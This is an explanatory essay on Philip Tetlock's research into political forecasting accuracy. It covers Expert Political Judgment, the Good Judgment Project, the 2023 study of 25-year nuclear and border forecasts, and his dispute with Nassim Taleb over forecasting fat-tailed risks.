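# Philip Tetlock on the Limits of Long-Range Forecasting

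## What Expert Political Judgment measured

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied since the 1980s how accurately people forecast political and economic events. He is known for two projects. In the first, which ran from the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected probability forecasts from several hundred professionals and compared them with what happened. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Here EPJ refers to both the study and the book. The second, the Good Judgment Project (GJP), was a team he led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015 and supplied most of the material for *Superforecasting* (2015), which Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner.

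People who write about the distant future usually cite EPJ for the claim that experts do no better than chance at forecasting politics more than about five years ahead. Tetlock himself has made a mild version of this claim. In a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, he and his co-author wrote that most experts forecasting five years ahead "perform only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman went further in his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), saying EPJ had demonstrated that accurate long-term political forecasting is, "to a good approximation, impossible".

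The claim combines two findings from the book. Across all the questions, the average expert barely beat a forecaster who knew nothing. Experts also scored worse on forecasts with a longer horizon, which is the time between a forecast and the date when it can be judged. Neither finding implies a cut-off at five years.

### The design

The study grew out of Cold War arguments over how to deal with the Soviet Union. Tetlock recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw the direction Mikhail Gorbachev would take, yet almost everyone had a compelling explanation for it afterwards. Vague predictions made such explanations easy, so he asked for numerical forecasts.

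His 284 participants were volunteers whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock promised them anonymity because wary professionals would not otherwise have taken part, and there were no public winners or losers. EPJ therefore measured how experts forecast when they have little at stake. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) later pointed out that nothing in this arrangement pushed people to do their best.

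The fullest public summary of the questions is in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 post Luke Muehlhauser wrote to help the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He drew on the book's methodological appendix. Most questions concerned about 60 nations in nine regions. Each expert made short-term and long-term forecasts for four nations, two inside his or her field and two outside it, on an average of seventeen variables per nation. Experts forecast, for example, whether the largest party in the legislature would lose that status, keep it or strengthen its position; whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of government expenditure; and whether the state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Special exercises covered subjects such as war in the Persian Gulf, entry into the euro, the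 spread of nuclear weapons and whether the NASDAQ was a bubble.

Most questions had three possible answers, exactly one of which would come true. Typically one was the status quo and the other two were changes in opposite directions. For economic growth, the answers might be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, and above 3.25 percent (an example from Jason Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*). The expert rated how likely each answer was on a scale from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

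This format probably explains why sources give two very different totals for the size of the study. Tetlock and Mellers's article gives about 29,000 predictions, and Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) gives some 28,000. Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review, excerpted in the blog post *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005), gives 82,361 forecasts. The larger figure probably counts probability estimates, while the smaller ones count questions, roughly a hundred per expert. A question with three answers takes three probabilities, so 82,361 estimates would come from about 27,450 questions if all had three answers, or from 28,000 if some 1,600 had two.

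### How the scoring works

Suppose a forecaster gives five possible events a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1. Four of the first five happen, and so does one of the second five.

Her **Brier score** is the average squared difference between her probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. She was off by 0.1 on eight forecasts and by 0.9 on two. Those errors square to 0.01 and 0.81, so her score is 0.17.

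**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events she gave a probability of 0.9 happened 80 percent of the time, and events she gave 0.1 happened 20 percent of the time, so she was off by 0.1 in each group. Squaring that error gives a calibration score of 0.01. A lower score is better here too.

**Discrimination** measures how well she separated the events that happened from those that did not. Half of the ten events happened overall, compared with 80 percent in one of her groups and 20 percent in the other. Each group's frequency differs from the overall frequency by 0.3, so her discrimination score is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Higher scores are better.

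The Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes plus the calibration score minus the discrimination score. The variance is 0.25 when half the events happen, so the Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. A forecaster who had said 0.5 every time would have had perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.25.

**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is another measure of discrimination. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with a tie counting as half. Her AUC is 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so hers would be the same if she had said 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Tetlock and colleagues mention that one of the rival teams in the later intelligence tournament preferred AUC to the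 Brier score for this reason. The main EPJ results are in calibration and discrimination.

### The benchmarks

Tetlock's best-known benchmark for forecasting scores is the "dart-throwing chimp", a hypothetical forecaster who gives every possible answer the same probability. If there are three answers, each gets a probability of one third.

An expert who does better than blind guessing can still lose to the chimp if she is overconfident. Suppose she always puts 0.8 on one of three answers and 0.1 on each of the others, and her favored answer is right half the time. Blind guessing would be right only a third of the time, yet her Brier score, averaged over the three answers, is about 0.25, which is worse than the chimp's 0.22.

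The experts were overconfident. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when they were 90 percent confident something would happen, it happened about 70 percent of the time. According to a reviewer of *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they considered sure things did not.

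Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing but slightly worse than simple rules that predict more of the same. Part of the reason is that people expect too much change. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, notes in its chapter-by-chapter summary of the book that forecasters gave change too high a probability and the status quo too low a one, and that experts did this more than non-experts. Someone who knew only the base rates (how often each kind of outcome occurs in comparable cases) could have done better by always predicting the most common outcome.

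Formal statistical models beat everyone by a wide margin. In his review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins identifies the strongest as generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables.

Tetlock also compared the experts with other people. Specialists had little or no advantage over "dilettantes", his term for professionals forecasting outside their own field. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts, and 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* describes them as worse than the chimp. So calling the experts "no better than a chimp" cannot mean that they were no better than anybody. Knowledge of politics helped up to about the level of a well-informed professional, after which further specialisation added very little.

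The economist Bryan Caplan has objected that Tetlock is too hard on experts, and the choice of questions partly supports his objection. How well experts do relative to chance depends on what they have to predict. Tetlock didn't ask them, for example, whether France would still exist in five years, which would have been easy to predict. Muehlhauser notes in the Open Philanthropy post that control of a legislature changes hands regularly in established democracies, which makes it very hard to predict even one or two elections ahead. Experts will score near chance in a study full of such questions, even if they know a great deal about matters that are easier to predict.

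### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts were more accurate than others, which the averages don't show. Tetlock found that accuracy was related to style of thinking, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no real difference. He called the experts hedgehogs or foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs, who "know one big thing", work within a single tradition, extend its main idea to every case and reach confident conclusions. Foxes, who "know many little things", draw on several traditions, tolerate contradictions and qualify what they say. Gardner and Tetlock describe hedgehogs as more likely to say "moreover" and foxes as more likely to say "however". The styles lie on a continuum, so the two groups overlapped.

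Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, partly because they changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock used probability theory to calculate how much each expert should have revised their beliefs, given the odds they had stated beforehand, and compared this with how much they did. Foxes made about 59 percent of the required revision and hedgehogs about 19 percent, according to Collins's notes. Foxes were also less likely to misremember their old forecasts as better than they had been.

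The split matters most for distant events. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting*, in a passage quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, that the weaker group did no better than random guessing overall and did worse than random guessing on longer-range forecasts. The stronger group beat random guessing by a small margin and only just beat rules such as "always predict no change". Tetlock also reports that forecasters who saw politics as cloudlike, with little regularity to exploit, predicted the longer-term future better than those who saw it as clocklike. Experts with a strong need for closure, a trait that goes with the hedgehog style, were especially prone to exaggerate how far they had beaten chance on longer-range forecasts in their own field.

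The near-chance average at long range therefore combines forecasters who did worse than chance with some who did modestly better. The differences between forecasters were not all luck, since, according to CXO Advisory's summary, the individuals who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their expertise.

### What happened to accuracy with distance

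Figure 2.4 of the book shows the scores for short-term and long-term forecasts, which Muehlhauser reproduced in his 2019 post. Tetlock told Muehlhauser that "short-term" meant one to two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five. EPJ also included questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had. Tetlock did not score the 25-year forecasts until the 2020s.

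Tetlock explained how to interpret the scores. A calibration score of .01 means that forecasters' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and .04 means 20 points. A discrimination score of .01 means that forecasters predicted about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes, and .04 means 24 percent. The table interprets the figures from the Open Philanthropy post in this way. The non-experts in the table are the people Tetlock called dilettantes.

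| Forecasts | Calibration (lower is better) | Average miss | Discrimination (higher is better) | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | 15 points | .027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | 16 points | .021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | 15 points | .023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | 14 points | .021 | 13% |

The experts' accuracy declined only slightly at longer range. They predicted about 16 percent of the variation at one to two years and about 13 percent at three to five, so they kept more than three quarters of their discrimination, which was poor to begin with. Muehlhauser remarks that the differences were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard that accuracy declines toward chance at five years. By these figures, accuracy fell toward chance but was still well above it.

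The non-experts' discrimination fell only from .023 at short range to .021 at long range, and their calibration improved. The specialists were modestly better at sorting likely outcomes from unlikely ones at short range, but that lead was gone at long range. Differences of .001 or .002 are too small to rely on, but the experts seem mainly to have lost the advantage of being specialists as the range increased.

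Experts could predict 13 percent of the variation and still score near chance, probably because their poor calibration roughly cancelled what they gained from discrimination. In the sum from the worked example, a forecaster gains from discrimination and loses from poor calibration, while the chimp, which gives every outcome a probability of one third, does neither. On short-term forecasts the experts gained .027 and lost .023, which puts them .004 ahead of the chimp. On long-term forecasts they gained .021 and lost .026, which puts them .005 behind. The calculation is rough, since it treats the chimp's calibration as perfect and lumps all the questions together, but it fits both halves of the popular claim. At three to five years the experts could still tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones, but they were so overconfident that they lost slightly more from poor calibration than they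 gained from discrimination. Moving all their probabilities some way back toward a third would probably have produced forecasts that beat the chimp.

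## The five-year limit and the 25-year test

EPJ's published scores hardly extend past five years, so until 2023 Tetlock's claims about longer horizons went beyond his own data. Those claims also changed over time.

### Tetlock's statements of the limit

In 2012 Tetlock and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Foreign Policy* about the *Global Trends* reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-term assessments for the US government, had used these reports since 1997 to look 15 to 20 years ahead. One early prediction was that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. Horowitz and Tetlock argued that if experts barely beat random guessing at five years, forecasting 15 to 20 years ahead must be harder still. In a passage reproduced in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, they doubted that anyone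 could do much better than chance at that range. They wanted the council to test this by attaching probabilities to its predictions and scoring them. They would have recommended the experiments even if they were 80 or 90 percent sure that the reports could not be improved, according to an extract in Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012).

Three years later Tetlock sounded more certain. On page 243 of *Superforecasting*, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes in his Open Philanthropy post, he writes that there is no evidence that political or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He adds that the accuracy of EPJ's experts "declined toward chance five years out". Both statements are defensible if read literally, but Tetlock had scored only a few of his own ten-year forecasts by then, so he also had little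 evidence that forecasts fail at that range.

The book gives different useful ranges for different forecasters. Its first chapter says that EPJ's experts approached the chimp's level three to five years out, while superforecasters, the people GJP selected for top accuracy, showed skill at horizons of three months to a year and a half. When Tetlock later used the phrase "1-to-5-year", he was describing the horizons that EPJ mainly tested, not claiming that experts have skill over that whole range. The book's appendix, reprinted in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, advises readers not to try to forecast some questions at all, such as who will win a presidential election twelve years away.

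Tetlock explains the limit with the butterfly effect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that a weather simulation could come out very differently if he entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. Small errors grow in a system like this. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. The political example in *Superforecasting* is Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who set himself on fire in December 2010 after the police took his cart. His act set off the protests that became the Arab Spring. An observer could have called Tunisia unstable in any year for decades beforehand without being any closer to knowing when an uprising would begin.

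This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can date a revolution years ahead, but it doesn't establish a five-year limit, and EPJ's scores don't show that butterfly effects caused the decline. Tetlock and Gardner allow for exceptions at long range and write that predictability depends on the subject and the circumstances as well as on how far ahead one is forecasting.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues rejected the strong version of the claim. They wrote that EPJ did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". They also denied that it showed experts to be no better than chimps, and complained that reviewers had exaggerated how badly experts did. Tetlock's own statements from 2012 and 2015 probably encouraged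 the exaggeration.

### What the Good Judgment Project can show

GJP collected far more forecasts than EPJ, but over much shorter horizons. The tournament had nearly 500 questions, and Muehlhauser notes that most of the forecasts were made one to six months ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 percent, so forecasters could not get good scores by predicting near-certainties.

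The best evidence on how accuracy changes with the forecasting horizon is a chart that Muehlhauser reproduces from GJP's unpublished fourth-year report. It plots AUC against the number of days left before a question closed. About 375 days out, ordinary forecasters were close to chance, while superforecasters were well above it and roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, though GJP had no questions long enough to check.

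The rise toward the closing date is less informative than it looks, because questions of the form "will X happen by date Y?" get easier as the date approaches even if nobody's foresight improves. If an event has a 5 percent chance of happening in any given month, a forecaster who knows only this rate should give it a 46 percent chance of happening within a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). If the event still hasn't happened, she should say 26 percent with six months left and 5 percent with one month left. Someone who gives the correct probability *p* can expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), so her expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.19 to 0.05. It improves because there is less time left for the event to happen, even though she has learned nothing about what causes it.

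AUC can rise in a similar way. Suppose people forecast whether each of many sets of three coin tosses will contain at least two heads. Before the first toss, every set has the same chance and the AUC is 0.5. After one toss, a forecaster can give 75 percent to the sets that began with heads and 25 percent to the others, for an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is 0.875 after two tosses and 1 after three, although nobody has predicted any of the tosses.

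Comparing different questions at different distances can make long-range forecasts look more accurate than short-range ones. For Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon analyzed 47,548 predictions on PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record forecasts on questions they mostly write themselves. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.149 at three to five years, and 0.140 for the 1,369 forecasts beyond five years. Lower scores are better, so people appear to have predicted the distant future best. Dillon suspects Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Any one question is harder to forecast from further away, but people may ask easier questions about the distant future.

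On Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for writing and judging questions, the crowd's forecasts were slightly less accurate at longer range, as one would expect. Over 798 yes-or-no questions, their Brier score was 0.151 with less than a year to go and about 0.17 further out. Both scores are much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent.

People on both sites expected too many things to happen, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast. Dillon's rough correction, fitted to the PredictionBook data, would lower a 60 percent forecast to about 55 percent if the answer was less than a year away and to about 41 percent if it was more than five years away. Dillon warns that the exact numbers are shaky, but EPJ's experts also gave change too high a probability.

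### The forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The 2023 paper avoids the problem of changing questions because the same people forecast the same outcomes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock had collected the forecasts as a sideline to EPJ. Few people expected to find any skill at 25 years, so he asked such questions only when he had the opportunity.

In 1988 he questioned 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997 he questioned 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists. Each group judged 21 potential nuclear powers, from Pakistan and Iran to Sweden and Nigeria, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders. (The 1997 group forecast nuclear war too, at horizons running out to 2097.)

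The nuclear question was whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock had asked about India only in 1988 and about the other two in both years, so the correct answer was yes in five of 42 cases, a base rate of 12 percent over 25 years. The border questions were whether a country would lose territory to a secessionist movement, or whether its boundary with a neighbor would change through force or negotiation. Nine of the 40 possible changes happened, or 23 percent, including South Sudan's secession and changes to the borders between Russia and Ukraine and between Serbia and Kosovo.

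Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear status as subjects to give forecasters "a fighting chance". Both change slowly and have known causes, whereas nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead. The researchers also left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which would have made the nuclear questions too easy.

The Brier scores below come from the paper. The AUC figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentaries on the paper.

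| Forecasts | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years | Brier score, 5 years | Brier score, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | .02 | .05 |
| Nuclear proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | .03 | .08 |
| Border change, specialists and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 | .06 | .15 |

The nuclear specialists were almost as good at telling future nuclear powers from other countries 25 years ahead as they were five years ahead. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that did go nuclear and 9 percent to those that did not. The generalists' averages were 52 and 13 percent. When the specialists put the probability of a country going nuclear above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists.

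The specialists' Brier scores got worse with distance, but those of simple rules got worse faster. Only one of the 42 nuclear answers was positive within five years, so always predicting no change would have scored .02, the same as the specialists. At 25 years the specialists scored .05, compared with .12 for that rule and .10 for giving every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On this measure, the specialists had a large lead over the simple rules at 25 years but none at five, the opposite of what one would expect from a five-year limit.

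Border changes were harder for everyone to predict. Accuracy fell more steeply, and the specialists did no better than the generalists. At 25 years both groups scored .15, only slightly better than the .17 they would have scored by always predicting the true base rate. Both groups also gave border changes too low a probability on average, so forecasters don't always expect too much change.

The proliferation specialists were also more consistent about how risk builds up over time. If a country has a 10 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people who started at 10 percent or more raised their later forecasts by less than the formula would give, apparently because they stayed too close to their first number. The specialists came closest to the formula, which assumes that the risk stays constant. But a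 forecaster may have good reasons to think that it won't.

### How much weight the results can bear

The study is small, an obvious weakness that Tetlock and colleagues readily admit. It had only 47 forecasters, and its nuclear results depend on three countries. The main comparison between specialists and generalists is highly significant by the usual statistical test, but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent cases. North Korea's single decision to test a bomb affects several of them, so the evidence is weaker than the significance level suggests.

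The conditions were poor as well. People judged about one country a minute, and in 1988 the study classified them as specialists or not based on a single yes-or-no question about their careers. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so they rounded estimates such as 2 or 3 percent, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and his coauthors say this made little difference to the Brier scores. But because of the rounding, the study provides very little evidence about how well people distinguish small risks from very small ones.

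A skeptic can also object that the nuclear questions were easy, since any attentive newspaper reader could have dismissed Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists still did better when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases. That test alone isn't convincing, because it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities. They also report that the advantage held when they added Iran, and when they added other countries that monitoring agencies were watching in 1997. These tests are more convincing, since the added countries never declared a bomb.

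In 2022 the authors and their colleagues considered which countries could have ended up with a different nuclear status, and judged this at least moderately plausible only for Iran. At 25 years, the specialists had given Iran a 52 percent chance of having nuclear weapons and the generalists 46 percent, so an Iranian bomb would have slightly increased the specialists' lead. The paper also tests a hypothetical arms race in which Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia went nuclear too. Everyone's scores got much worse, but the specialists stayed ahead. In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless write that the lead would "vanish fast" if a nuclear-armed Iran set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. It did not vanish in the simulated race, though it might in a wider one.

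The curves that Tetlock and his coauthors fit to the scores and extend for a century are less persuasive. On these curves, the nuclear specialists' forecasts would still beat a constant forecast of 50 percent at 100 years, while border forecasts would fall to that level just after 50 years. Always forecasting 50 percent is a very poor strategy for rare events, so beating it proves little. The researchers themselves say that a strong case for skill that far ahead would need a theory and not just an extrapolation.

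To settle the argument, they propose that both sides place bets before the next study. In their illustration, a skeptic predicts that specialists will have an advantage of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an optimist predicts 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These are effect sizes, which compare the average gap between the groups with how much the gap varies. An advantage of 0.4, which the nuclear specialists had, would be four standard deviations from the skeptic's prediction and about 1.3 from the optimist's, so the skeptic would find it hard to dismiss as luck.

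### Why expertise helped with bombs and not borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in his commentary that the difference lies in "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome. Specialists have an advantage when regularity is moderate, because generalists can predict very regular processes just as well and nobody can predict very irregular ones. A specialist can check for the materials, skills and political decisions needed to build a bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons. Treisman also pointed out that forecasting further ahead can be easier. In his own research, the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long run than the short run.

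This explanation fits the results, but Treisman offered it after seeing them. It would be more convincing if someone rated subjects for regularity first and then predicted where specialists would do well. Tetlock and colleagues suggest one such test for 2024 to 2049, in which generalists would get a checklist of the conditions for acquiring nuclear weapons. If the causes are regular, the checklist should bring the generalists closer to the specialists' accuracy. A similar checklist for border changes should help less.

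Etel Solingen, who studies nuclear proliferation, suggested that the generalists' errors came from neorealism, a view many scholars held at the time. Neorealists think that states must ultimately provide for their own security because no higher authority will protect them, which implies that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would eventually want a bomb. The generalists did give higher probabilities than the specialists for most of the countries that neorealists would expect to want one, including Taiwan (7 percent against 1) and Saudi Arabia (14 percent against 6). Germany and Iran were exceptions.

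But the generalists also gave higher probabilities to the 12 places that were not neorealist suspects, 8 percent on average against 4, and lower ones to the three countries that did go nuclear. Their forecasts were consistently closer to the middle, as one would expect from people who knew less. Neorealism may have influenced them, but their lack of knowledge alone could explain these figures.

Paul Poast, who works on international relations, questioned how useful such forecasts are even when they are accurate. A president who learns that Iran has a 30 percent chance of going nuclear will want to know how sanctions or a military threat would change that number. Duck of Minerva had raised a related problem in 2012: if governments act on a long-range forecast, they may change the future it describes. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept Poast's criticism. They cite John Maynard Keynes, often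 credited with foreseeing in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles would lead to German resentment and another war. They argue that even if he was right about the danger, nobody in 1919 could have foreseen the rise of the Nazi Party or the policy of appeasement, and that many critics of the treaty may later have supported appeasing Hitler.

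## The dispute with Nassim Taleb over extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, at first admired Tetlock's work. His book *The Black Swan* (2007) is about events that nothing in the past pointed to, that have an enormous impact, and that people explain afterwards as if they had been predictable. In the prologue, he mocks people who project oil prices thirty years ahead when they cannot predict them for next summer. He praises EPJ in the book for showing how poorly calibrated political experts are, which supported his view.

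Tetlock and Taleb agreed about long-range forecasting. When Tetlock dismissed ten-year political forecasts in *Superforecasting*, he listed Taleb among those who agreed with him. But Taleb concluded that people should prepare for surprises instead of trying to predict them, while Tetlock looked for people who could predict better. In a 2020 tweet, Tetlock wrote that Taleb loved *Expert Political Judgment*, which fit his worldview, and hated *Superforecasting*, which undercut it.

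Tetlock suspected a double standard. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), he, Lu and Mellers ask why Brier scores can show that experts are badly calibrated but not that talented generalists are well calibrated. Taleb could reasonably answer that experts who fail at yes/no questions are unlikely to do better at harder ones, while success at yes/no questions proves little about anything else. He would still have to accept that the superforecasters were good at yes/no questions.

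### The joint paper and the break

Taleb and Tetlock (2013) tried to settle the matter together in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. They separated "binary" predictions, which have a yes/no answer, from "vanilla" ones, where the outcome can take many values. Whether a company will make a profit is a binary question, but its owners care whether the profit is one dollar or ten billion. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* uses the First World War as an example. A few people foresaw a war among Europe's great powers, but virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million. Taleb and Tetlock warned that people often answer the easier binary question and think they have answered the other one.

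The collaboration soon failed. Tetlock says he and Taleb split over whether to put probabilities on extreme risks, which Tetlock considered necessary for setting priorities. He had also invited Taleb to help the US intelligence community design forecasting exercises that took such risks into account. Taleb refused, and later said he thought tournaments were unsuited to extreme risks. The quarrel also became personal. Tetlock blocked Taleb on Twitter in 2019 and a year later called the affair "a messy divorce".

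*Superforecasting* contains Tetlock's first full reply. Taleb's remedy for black swans is to make institutions "antifragile", so that they withstand shocks or even gain from them. Tetlock objects that nobody can do this for every possible threat. Governments have to choose which threats to prepare for, which requires some idea of how likely each one is.

Tetlock also doubts that most so-called black swans deserve the name. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) went through the list of them in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* report, including pandemics, cyberattacks and the collapse of the European Union. He called these "grayish" swans, since any group of informed people would have produced much the same list. A truly black swan would be something like proof of parallel universes. Forecasters can look for early signs of grayish swans.

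Tetlock conceded that it is very hard to measure anyone's calibration on events with a probability of one in a million or less. He suggested checking whether forecasters are at least consistent. Someone who gives the same probability of being paralyzed in a car accident in the next week and in the next year has probably made a mistake. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was in the room, objected that a forecaster could be inconsistent and still be fairly accurate. Tetlock answered only that it was reasonable to try making forecasters more consistent.

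### Why a probability can miss the harm

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) begins with a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up, although he has bet on it going down. His forecast and his bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent. A rise is more likely, but on average the market will lose 2.3 percent.

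The same problem arises with wars and pandemics, but it is much worse because deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values can dominate the total. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1 percent chance to a war that kills more than a million people. The expected death toll would be 10,000, the product of the two numbers, only if every such war killed exactly a million people.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the correct formula. If *K* is the threshold and P(*x*) is the probability that the harm exceeds *x*, then

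expected harm from events above *K* = *K* × P(*K*) + ∫ P(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

In the example, the product is 10,000 deaths. The integral adds the deaths beyond the first million in each war, weighting each by the probability that the death toll reaches it.

The size of the integral depends on how quickly P(*x*) falls. Taleb's standard case is a Pareto tail, in which P(*x*) is proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is the tail index. When α is 3, a war twice as large is one eighth as likely, and when α is 1 it is half as likely. For a Pareto tail, the integral is *K* × P(*K*) / (α − 1), or 1/(α − 1) times the product. The table applies this formula to the same forecast, a 1 percent chance of more than a million deaths.

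| Tail index α | Integral compared with product | Expected deaths | Average toll of a war above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | half as large | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2 | equal | 20,000 | 2 million |
| 1.1 | ten times as large | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A forecaster could get a perfect calibration score for the 1 percent, and a government would still not know which row applies. The probability and the expected harm can even move in opposite directions. If the chance of such a war falls from 2 percent to 1 percent while α falls from 3 to 1.1, expected deaths rise from 30,000 to 110,000.

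Taleb treats the number of deaths a war can cause as unlimited because the actual limit is so remote. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, the integral is finite, but the integral would still be about nine times the product at α = 1 and nearly 180 times at α = 0.5. It would also depend heavily on the largest wars, for which there are the least data.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo applied the argument to COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2022. They were answering the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had warned early in the pandemic against making decisions without reliable data. They put the tail index of pandemic deaths below 1, which means there is no true average to forecast. Even with an index of about 1.13, one would need 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations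 allow for a bell-shaped distribution. They advise treating any variable with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, a rule that Cirillo repeats in his section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020).

They accept that some things can still be known. The tail index is much easier to estimate than the average, and they recommend extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values. The Dutch use it to build dikes for the highest seas they can expect, since the average sea level is of little use for that purpose. For threats that can spread and multiply through a whole system, the authors want evidence that something is harmless before anyone accepts the risk.

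They also accept that yes/no outcomes can be forecast, and suggest that people choose to forecast them for that reason. They call this practice the "superforecasting" masquerade. In a footnote, they write that using "sports-like" tournaments to assess extreme risks violates elementary probability theory.

### What better probabilities can buy

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers took "masquerade" as close to an accusation of fraud. They replied that the tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. The intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would be settled soon, and GJP supplied them. On more than 400 questions, its Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of the official control group, rival teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. They compare dismissing this to dismissing a 30 percent improvement in human eyesight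 because people still can't see predators miles away.

Their main argument uses signal detection theory, which describes the trade-off between missing real threats and raising false alarms. Any forecaster can catch more threats by sounding the alarm at a lower probability, but will then raise more false alarms. A forecaster with better discrimination raises fewer false alarms while catching the same share of threats. In an illustrative model based loosely on GJP results, superforecasters who catch 50 percent of true events raise false alarms on 16 percent of non-events, compared with 31 percent for ordinary forecasters. To catch 84 percent, superforecasters raise false alarms on 50 percent of non-events and ordinary forecasters on 67 percent.

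On this account, the two research programs have different aims. GJP tried to improve the trade-off, while Taleb argues that the threshold for raising an alarm should be very low when the whole system is at risk. Tetlock and colleagues consider where to set that threshold a value judgment for policymakers.

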